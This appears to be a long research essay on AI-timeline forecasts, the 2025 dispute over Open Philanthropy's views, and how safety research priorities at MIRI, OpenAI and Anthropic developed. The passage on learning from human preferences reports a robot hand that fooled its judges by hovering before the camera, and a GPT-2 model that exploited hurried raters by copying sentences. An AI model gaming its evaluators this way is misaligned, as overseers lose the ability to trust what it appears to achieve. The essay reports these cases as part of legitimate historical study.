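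Kokotajlo had a small piece of evidence about the second effect. In an earlier post he had asked readers for two forecasts, one based only on their own reasoning and one that also took account of what other people thought. The timelines based only on their own reasoning were noticeably shorter, so these readers were deferring to people with longer timelines, perhaps including AI researchers who had never heard that anyone was keeping quiet. Kokotajlo called this weak evidence, and his readers weren't a random sample. But it goes against the idea that the community's leaders had frightened it into short timelines. Pace's two examples from 2019 went the other way, and people seem to have moved towards the views of whoever they trusted.

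All of this dates from after GPT-3. By the time of the exchange, anyone who expected short timelines because of scaling could point to GPT-3 and OpenAI's published curves. If people were still evasive, they may have had other arguments in mind, or may have been following habits from earlier years.

### Forecasters outside the community

If silence was the main cause of late forecasts, outsiders with no norm of keeping quiet should have done better.

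AI researchers did not move their forecasts much earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers newly contacted in 2019, the year of GPT-2, gave human-level machine intelligence a 50 per cent chance by 2060, almost the same as in 2016. Those who had also answered the earlier survey moved their forecast from 2062 to 2076. In 2022, two years after GPT-3, the combined forecast in *2022 ai expert survey results* was 2059, only two years earlier than the comparable figure for 2016.

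The clearest numbers come from a forecasting tournament about risks to humanity, held between June and October 2022. The superforecasters who took part, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, expected the most expensive training run to cost about $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050.

Stanford University's AI Index later estimated that Meta spent about $170 million training its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024. That is nearly five times the forecast for 2024 and more than the forecast for 2030. Such estimates depend on how hardware costs are counted, but the gap remains under any reasonable method.

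In a report published in 2020, Cotra, an insider, had projected a $1 billion training run in 2025. The superforecasters' figures imply about $42 million for that year, if costs grew steadily between the dates they forecast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such costs, estimated that xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest runs of 2025, cost $490 million. By that estimate, Cotra's projection was too high by a factor of two, and the superforecasters' was too low by a factor of nearly twelve.

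The superforecasters also did worse on mathematics. AI systems first reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Yudkowsky had given this at least a 16 per cent chance of happening by 2025, and Paul Christiano had given it 8 per cent. Yudkowsky remembered the superforecasters' estimate as 1 per cent, but someone who looked it up found that it was 5 per cent, still the lowest of the three.

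Outsiders' forecasts may have been wrong partly because insiders were secretive. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, while the tournament was under way, and the AI Index estimates that it cost $78 million. By that estimate, OpenAI had already spent twice what the superforecasters expected for 2024, but it didn't announce the model until March 2023. This was commercial secrecy, though, and had nothing to do with people on LessWrong keeping their timelines to themselves.

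By 2022 the argument for scaling was public. The superforecasters could read the papers, Branwen's essay and Cotra's report, and could talk to specialists who expected much faster progress, but they weren't persuaded. Jacob Steinhardt, one of Karnofsky's advisers in 2016, commissioned separate forecasts from professional forecasters, and these were also far too low. Since people with access to the arguments still expected slow progress, it seems unlikely that publishing the same arguments in 2017 would have changed most minds.

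Some evidence suggests that outsiders were not so badly wrong. The 2016 survey also asked AI researchers about 32 specific milestones, and after ChatGPT came out, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their median predictions with what had happened. It judged the predictions "just right" overall, although it acknowledged that deciding whether AI had reached a milestone was hard and subjective. Researchers may have been better at predicting particular tasks than at predicting AGI, or people may have been unusually bad at predicting the cost of training runs. In either case, the outsiders' record does not support the idea that the community would have forecast much better without its reticence.

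### The dispute of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, Yudkowsky asked people with inside knowledge of Open Philanthropy to correct his account of its past. Open Philanthropy was the largest funder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He believed that both the organisation and the movement around it had promoted bad timelines over saner ones. As late as 2020, he wrote, Open Philanthropy's position seemed to centre on Cotra's median of 30 years, and leaders who disagreed mostly favoured a longer one. He recalled staff telling him in person that her report reflected the organisation's view.

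Yudkowsky wanted proof that people whose median forecast for AGI was under 30 years away had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. He did not count internal debate or a published concession that there was a 10 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. He compared that concession to a man in an expensive suit interrupting the call to the lifeboats to announce a 10 per cent chance that the ship will take on enough water to sink as early as next week.

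Several people told him he was wrong about what people believed. MacAskill had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally had shorter timelines than those in Cotra's report. Ord thought his 2017 exercise refuted the charge against Oxford. A defender on LessWrong wrote that many Open Philanthropy staff had median timelines under 30 years, and that the organisation took such views seriously in its grants. Others pointed out that Cotra had said in her report's footnotes that advisers she respected had shorter timelines, and that she had shortened her own considerably within two years.

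Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, thought that Yudkowsky overstated the beliefs but had the direction of the difference right. He had seen the reports as earnest attempts by staff to find out what was true and to share their reasoning so that others could engage with it. Yudkowsky replied that they were certainly earnest, but that it was hard to keep one's timelines from being influenced by what appeals to funders and friends, and that Open Philanthropy hadn't realised this.

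The two sides were partly addressing different questions, since his critics had evidence about what people believed and he was asking what the organisation had promoted. If MacAskill is right, both sides can be correct. Many people around Open Philanthropy expected AGI sooner than 2050, while its most detailed and most quoted public forecast gave 2050. An outsider would then have thought these people expected AGI later than they did, which is the bias Kokotajlo described.

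Deliberate concealment explains at most part of this. The 2018 talk is an example if the attendee's memory is accurate, since the hosts demanded confidentiality about short timelines. But Cotra's report gave her own honest estimate. A colleague with a median of 2035 would have needed a year or more to produce a report of similar quality, and most people with a hunch don't do that much work to support it. A detailed public model can be taken as the whole organisation's view simply because nobody else there has published one.

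Yudkowsky also denied that the superforecasters were independent. He suspected that their organisers had sensed which kinds of disagreement Open Philanthropy wanted to hear, and noted that its later contest for essays challenging its views had given all the prizes to arguments for longer timelines or lower risk. Open Philanthropy has said that it didn't specifically fund the 2022 tournament, although in December 2022 it recommended $6.3 million in grants for the organisers' later research. A participant in the dispute objected more convincingly that if the superforecasters had been trying to please Open Philanthropy, they would have moved towards its published forecasts, which predicted far larger training runs than the superforecasters did.

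Critics asked what Yudkowsky himself had predicted. He said that he had mainly argued nobody knew, and had called Cotra's timelines too long only when pressed for a direction. Critics instead collected his public remarks as evidence of his forecast. In December 2021 he wrote that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050. A year later he guessed that a child conceived then "may have a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, which would be in about 2028. One critic thought it unfair to call people who forecast 2050 fools without committing to a date, and argued that Yudkowsky's implied forecast would look worse than Cotra's if AI able to destroy humanity arrived after 2037.

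### Why nobody can grade the medians yet

That critic put the chance of such a late arrival at close to 50 per cent. Others in the discussion disagreed more widely. One cited Anthropic's public expectation of a "country of geniuses in a data center" by early 2027. Matthew Barnett, who also studies AI timelines, still considered 2050 a reasonable median for transformative AI as Cotra had defined it, though his own median was about 2045. The definition matters because a system could outperform experts at most intellectual work for years before the world economy grew by 20 per cent a year.

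Ordinary members of these forums now expect advanced AI much sooner than they used to. In *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, run on the Effective Altruism Forum with answers starting at 2026, the median year for AI that can do the intellectual tasks of human experts was 2035, and about 15 per cent of voters chose 2030 or earlier. The corresponding median for LessWrong was 2030. LessWrong's median for the singularity was 2040, half a century earlier than in 2013, though a different set of people answered. Cotra's forecast has also moved earlier. By 2025 she gave a 50 per cent chance that a milestone somewhat weaker than transformative AI would be reached by 2031 or 2032, about five times the probability in her original model.

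These changes show that people now think the old medians were too late, but the old forecasts could still have been reasonable. A median of 2050 is consistent with AGI arriving in 2032 or 2070, and a single arrival date gives only limited evidence about which of two forecasters was more accurate. For example, Cotra in 2020 put a 15 per cent chance on transformative AI by 2036. If another forecaster had said 40 per cent and it arrives by then, that forecaster will have given 2.7 times as much probability to the outcome as Cotra did. If it doesn't, Cotra will have given 1.4 times as much.

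## Effects on research priorities

Safety researchers who expected AGI to come from larger neural networks had good reason to study neural networks, while those who thought AGI still needed major new ideas had more reason to work on theory that might apply to any design. If reticence hid the case for scaling from people who were choosing what to work on, some of them may have chosen the wrong work. But this could only have happened to people who had not heard the case elsewhere and would have changed their plans if they had. MIRI, the forums' main centre of theoretical work, probably met neither condition.

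### Agent foundations

MIRI published its first research agenda in 2014, three years before the earliest recollections of people keeping quiet about AI timelines. The agenda was about agent foundations, the mathematics of idealized reasoning and decision-making. In textbook theory, an agent is separate from its environment, like a chess player looking down at the board, but a real AI would be part of the world it reasoned about, much smaller than that world, and would have to reason about itself.

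The programme's best-known result, logical induction (2016), concerns probabilities for mathematical statements. Nobody has calculated the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi, so a sensible reasoner should give a 10 per cent chance that it is 7, even though the answer is already fixed. MIRI's researchers treated such a probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. They described a way to set prices so that no trader with limited computing power could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. The procedure is far too slow to use in practice.

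Nate Soares (2018) wrote in *2018 Update* that machine learning researchers did not use results like this and were not supposed to. He valued them as "deconfusion", because a few years earlier nobody could have written down any theory of the subject. Yudkowsky had made the same point with a story about people trying to reach the Moon before they understood calculus or Newton's laws.

A preference for theory best explains this programme. Soares wrote that most people at MIRI shared a taste for understanding foundations, and that for years only an unusual kind of mathematician could speed up the work. Hiring such mathematicians reinforced the preference, since an organisation that employs them will tend to find foundational questions the most promising. Secrecy about scaling does not explain the programme, because Moravec and Legg had already published their forecasts and MIRI's staff knew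 the arguments.

### The 2016 agenda on machine learning

MIRI once planned for something close to prosaic AI. In the spring of 2016 it announced that half its research team would begin work on a new agenda. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveyed eight research areas for keeping increasingly capable learning systems in line with their operators' interests. It addressed how to specify the right objective and how to avoid disasters when the objective is slightly wrong. One of the eight areas was how a human can supervise a system that understands its task better than the supervisor does.

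The agenda assumed that there might be little time before AGI and that the technology might not be much more principled than existing deep learning, according to a reply later that year to a reader's question under *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*. The writer called this scenario relatively pessimistic but was somewhat optimistic that good outcomes were possible in it. MIRI had publicly described this possibility and assigned people to work on it before the alarm of 2017.

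MIRI reduced its focus on the agenda's problems during 2017, according to its *2017 in review* (2018). It still considered them highly important but had found them "less obviously tractable" than its other work. It had also become interested in subsystem alignment, which concerns the risk that parts of an AI may pursue their own goals.

Half the team was only three people: Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch. Taylor left MIRI in 2017, and Critch moved to a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, at about the same time. We can't tell from the published record whether the agenda stalled because they left or they left partly because it had stalled. Losing two of the three explains why work slowed, but MIRI was hiring during this period and could have replaced them. The work probably didn't recover because MIRI preferred theoretical research.

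The timing also counts against the idea that MIRI dropped the agenda because it hadn't heard the case for short timelines. In April 2017, MIRI announced that its senior staff now thought AGI might come sooner than they had believed. That should have made an agenda designed for short timelines more attractive, but MIRI moved away from it that year.

### The research directions of 2017 and 2018

*MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* announced that MIRI would explore new research directions, while continuing with agent foundations, because its view of the strategic situation had changed. Soares described the new directions a year later, without the technical details. MIRI wanted new foundations for optimization that would be transparent from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a neural network's parameters. It also wanted to find parts of thinking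 that people could understand as thinking, and to run experiments on some of the deeper alignment problems. The researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians, and did not expect it to perform tasks like recognizing cats in pictures soon.

Soares gave urgency as a reason for the new work. Many of his colleagues were alarmed by how fast machine learning was advancing, and the work could use good engineers as well as rare mathematicians. But some of the ideas predated this alarm, since MIRI researcher Benya Fallenstein had begun a predecessor of the work about three years earlier, around 2015. Short timelines may have persuaded MIRI to expand that earlier work.

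Soares also accepted much of the case for scaling. He wrote that people did not need to understand intelligence to reach AGI, because evolution had produced human minds through trial and error alone. But this worried him, because evolution had selected people for spreading their genes, yet people use birth control. Training a large network to pursue one goal might similarly produce a system that pursued another. He thought that AGI built on the principles of existing systems would be too opaque to align, even if researchers made those systems much more robust.

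Soares's disagreement with people like Paul Christiano was mainly about whether anyone could make a scaled-up network safe. A better public argument that scaling would work might have made him more anxious without making him more interested in working on neural networks.

In writing about short timelines, Soares described two ways in which MIRI might succeed. Its results might resemble interval arithmetic, in which a computer calculates upper and lower bounds instead of a single number. For example, the square root of a number between 1.9 and 2.1 is between 1.37 and 1.45. This makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster. Or the results might resemble probability theory, which cannot recognise a cat by itself but helped researchers invent programs that can. In that case, publishing could speed up AI.

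Soares called this second scenario "relatively less important in worlds where AGI timelines are short", because MIRI's ideas would not have time to influence capabilities. He was referring to the work's danger, not its usefulness. But he added that if deep learning was already close to AGI, most of the work's value would come from "its direct applicability to deep-learning-based systems", an awkward standard for research into an alternative to deep learning. He did not want to commit MIRI to a plan that was safe only if timelines were short, and its staff disagreed about how short they were.

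Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, Soares reported that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the subject was too hard, or whether the underlying theory was flawed. They had lost hope partly because they were moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others began different experiments. MIRI continued its work on agent foundations, which the announcement did not cover.

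Secrecy may have contributed to the failure, although Soares didn't list it as a cause. When he announced the nondisclosure policy, he expected it to make hiring harder and deprive MIRI of useful outside criticism. Such criticism might have exposed a flaw in the theory sooner. But Soares had also reported that his colleagues thought more freely in closed sessions, and outsiders had often misunderstood the work MIRI did publish. MIRI never released enough of the research for anyone to judge, so the difficulty of the problem is at least as good an explanation.

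MIRI made the announcement seven months after GPT-3, when anyone could read the argument for scaling. Its leaders wrote that their next directions would probably not resemble anything popular outside MIRI, and that they remained pessimistic about most other proposals. This suggests that ignorance of the scaling argument was not what had kept MIRI away from neural networks. Their one attempt with language models was a side project in November 2021, when they offered to pay for stories annotated with a narrator's reasoning so that researchers could train a model to show its thoughts.

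Individual researchers were more willing to change. Evan Hubinger was already comparing eleven proposals for making prosaic AI safe while at MIRI in 2020, and he later joined Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Buck Shlegeris left MIRI and helped to start Redwood Research, which in its early experiments trained language models not to describe injuries. These moves suggest that some people would have worked on language models earlier if they had been convinced earlier. But by then they had also seen GPT-3, which may have persuaded them when essays alone would not have.

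### What believers in present methods worked on

Most researchers who expected much more progress from existing methods joined AI laboratories. Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016, and Christiano followed in January 2017, two months after he published his post on prosaic AI. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Amodei, Christiano, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and two others published in June 2016, listed safety problems that researchers could study in existing systems, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase to finish sooner. Three of the six were the friends who had advised Karnofsky on his forecast.

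In June 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Shane Legg, showed how a program could learn a goal that nobody knew how to write down. A person watched pairs of short video clips of the program's behaviour and chose the better one. A second network learned to give each clip a score that predicted these choices, and the program then practised getting high scores. If the network gives two clips total scores of R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is:

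P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the scores differ by 2, the chance is 88 per cent. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 such choices, which took a person less than an hour. They also found that the program could fool its judges. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so it only appeared to be holding the ball.

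In September 2019 an overlapping group at OpenAI applied the method to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. After 5,000 human comparisons, the model could continue a story in a more cheerful or more descriptive style, and people preferred its versions to the original model's well over 80 per cent of the time. It did worse at summarising. After 60,000 comparisons it mostly copied whole sentences from the article, because hurried judges favoured copied sentences, which contained few mistakes. A programming error once reversed the sign of the score, so the model was trained overnight to produce the text that judges rated worst.

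Olah worked on the opacity that had bothered Yudkowsky in 2008. At Google, and from 2018 at OpenAI, he and his colleagues tried to work out what the individual parts of image-recognition networks do. In March 2020 they described a unit that detected cars by combining units for windows at the top with units for wheels at the bottom. This showed that researchers could understand parts of a trained network without replacing gradient descent. It didn't refute Soares's claim about opacity, because a network that recognises images is much simpler than an AGI.

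Researchers could do this work without arguing for the scaling hypothesis on a forum. Someone who suspected that larger networks would work could join a laboratory that owned the hardware and test the idea. Such jobs may have kept well-informed people out of the public debate more often than fear of speeding up AI did. Employees also have less free time and may need permission to publish. Amodei is the clearest case, since he wrote his memo on scaling for colleagues and published experiments instead. Christiano was an exception who kept writing publicly about his research plans while working at OpenAI.

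An open argument might have brought more people into this kind of research, but there was a limit to how much earlier they could have studied language models. OpenAI released GPT-1 less than two years before GPT-3, so an outsider persuaded in 2017 would at first have had no similar model to experiment on. Interpretability was less constrained, because image-recognition networks had been available for years and needed little hardware to study. A student who avoided the subject because nobody had explained why neural networks might lead to AGI could therefore have lost several years. Nobody has shown how many such students there were. Christiano's argument of November 2016 was public, and some who read it may have disagreed or preferred mathematics.

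### Grants and short timelines

Funders could influence far more researchers than a forum post could. In the dispute that Yudkowsky started in December 2025, the person who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, evidently Karnofsky, replied that he had spent significant time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if AGI was ten, five or three years away, to be sure that it was taking the best opportunities in each case. He had felt that a 10 to 50 per cent chance by 2036 was plenty to justify urgent action.

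Another commenter, apparently Shlegeris writing as an outsider, thought most of the organisation's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at scenarios with timelines shorter than 30 years and a risk of disaster above 10 per cent. By his account, many staff believed these scenarios were easier to influence. He gave this as his impression and did not count the grants.

A funder can reasonably do this even if it expects AGI to come late. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report gave a 15 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036. Suppose a grant does ten times as much good if AI arrives by then, which was roughly Christiano's guess about an hour of safety work. The share of the grant's expected benefit that comes from the early scenario is:

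(0.15 × 10) / (0.15 × 10 + 0.85 × 1) ≈ 64 per cent

Anyone who accepts these figures should choose grants mainly for how well they would work if AI came early. If a grant would do only twice as much good in the early scenario, the share falls to 26 per cent. So if a funder's staff already thought early scenarios were much easier to influence, openly stated short timelines would have changed its choices less than one might expect.

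These are recollections by people with reputations at stake, but Karnofsky wrote at the time, in 2016, that AI would probably have remained one of Open Philanthropy's causes even if he had not believed in a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, though he would not have made it such a high priority. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, mainly hoping to influence how it handled safety, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Amodei and Christiano were working at OpenAI and advising Open Philanthropy at the same time, so people who took scaling seriously had influence at both organizations.

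Yudkowsky argued that a funder that tells researchers AGI is probably many years away and unlikely to kill everyone, but offers to pay for some papers just in case, tends to get papers that do more harm than good. In his view, the funder selects people who like that attitude, and the researchers learn what pleases the funder. Staff had told him that the judges of MIRI's own applications would hold roughly the views in Cotra's report and in a report by Joe Carlsmith, which put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5 per cent.

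His mechanism is plausible, but his example was the superforecasters' low estimate for the Mathematical Olympiad, which came from a tournament that Open Philanthropy says it didn't specifically fund. He also had no estimate of how much each effect mattered. A researcher from a centre that Open Philanthropy funded recalled almost the opposite. He had asked an Open Philanthropy staff member for their opinion, and they refused because they did not want grantees to adopt the funder's beliefs. He found this frustrating and told them that he and his colleagues were perfectly capable of disagreeing.

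MIRI's own funding doesn't fit Yudkowsky's account very well either. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020, the year of Cotra's report. Its first grant, in 2016, was only $500,000, but Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and outside reviewers had doubts about MIRI's papers, which would have been a reason for caution whatever they thought about timelines. One commenter had also heard that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks and that Open Philanthropy feared losing credibility if it became too closely linked to MIRI.

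Better evidence that timelines affected the balance between policy and technical research comes from someone who appears to be Karnofsky. He recalled that many people with the shortest timelines wanted Open Philanthropy to fund alignment research more aggressively and put less effort into policy. Some also wanted it to give out money as fast as it could. He resisted, and still thought in 2025 that following their advice would often have made things worse. A funder run by the people with the shortest timelines might therefore have paid for more technical work. But he disagreed with them about both the timelines and what short timelines implied, and he might not have changed his mind on either point if they had given their reasons publicly.

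### Safety researchers who advanced scaling

Critics of the laboratories objected that believers in scaling had acted on their beliefs. In 2025 a long LessWrong essay accused safety-minded researchers at OpenAI, and later at Anthropic, of having driven the scaling they said they were worried about. A reader new to the field called Amodei one of the key engines behind it and wondered whether AI would have advanced as quickly without him. The essay's author added that most safety funding had gone towards making safe whatever the companies were expected to build anyway, and little had gone to groups that tried to restrict what they built.

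The facts support much of this. Amodei led the work on GPT-3, and four of the ten people who wrote OpenAI's scaling-laws paper later helped found Anthropic. Learning from human preferences also made language models much more useful. In early 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was about 135 times larger. Later that year OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT.

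Amodei has since said in interviews that scaling and safety were connected from the start. He said the first language models were not capable enough for training on human feedback to achieve much, so the researchers wanted larger ones. In 2019, GPT-2 produced summaries by copying text, which is consistent with this explanation, although OpenAI attributed the copying largely to hurried judges. Anthropic argued in 2023 that some dangers appear only in very capable models, so safety researchers need access to the most advanced ones. These are good reasons to study large models, but weaker reasons to build them first or to publish equations that help others build them. Ambition and commercial interest would also have favored building larger models.

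It is also unclear how much the safety researchers contributed. Ilya Sutskever had been urging people to train very large networks since 2014, and Alec Radford, who led the work on GPT-1, was not known as a safety researcher. OpenAI might have built something like GPT-3 without Amodei, though perhaps later. Christiano argued in January 2023 that learning from human preferences had only a small effect on when AGI would arrive, because companies would soon have found other ways to make their models useful. Critics on LessWrong replied that ChatGPT had brought in a great deal of investment, and that a delay of even a year or two would have been valuable.

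Anthropic had a version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and said it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude commercially the following March.
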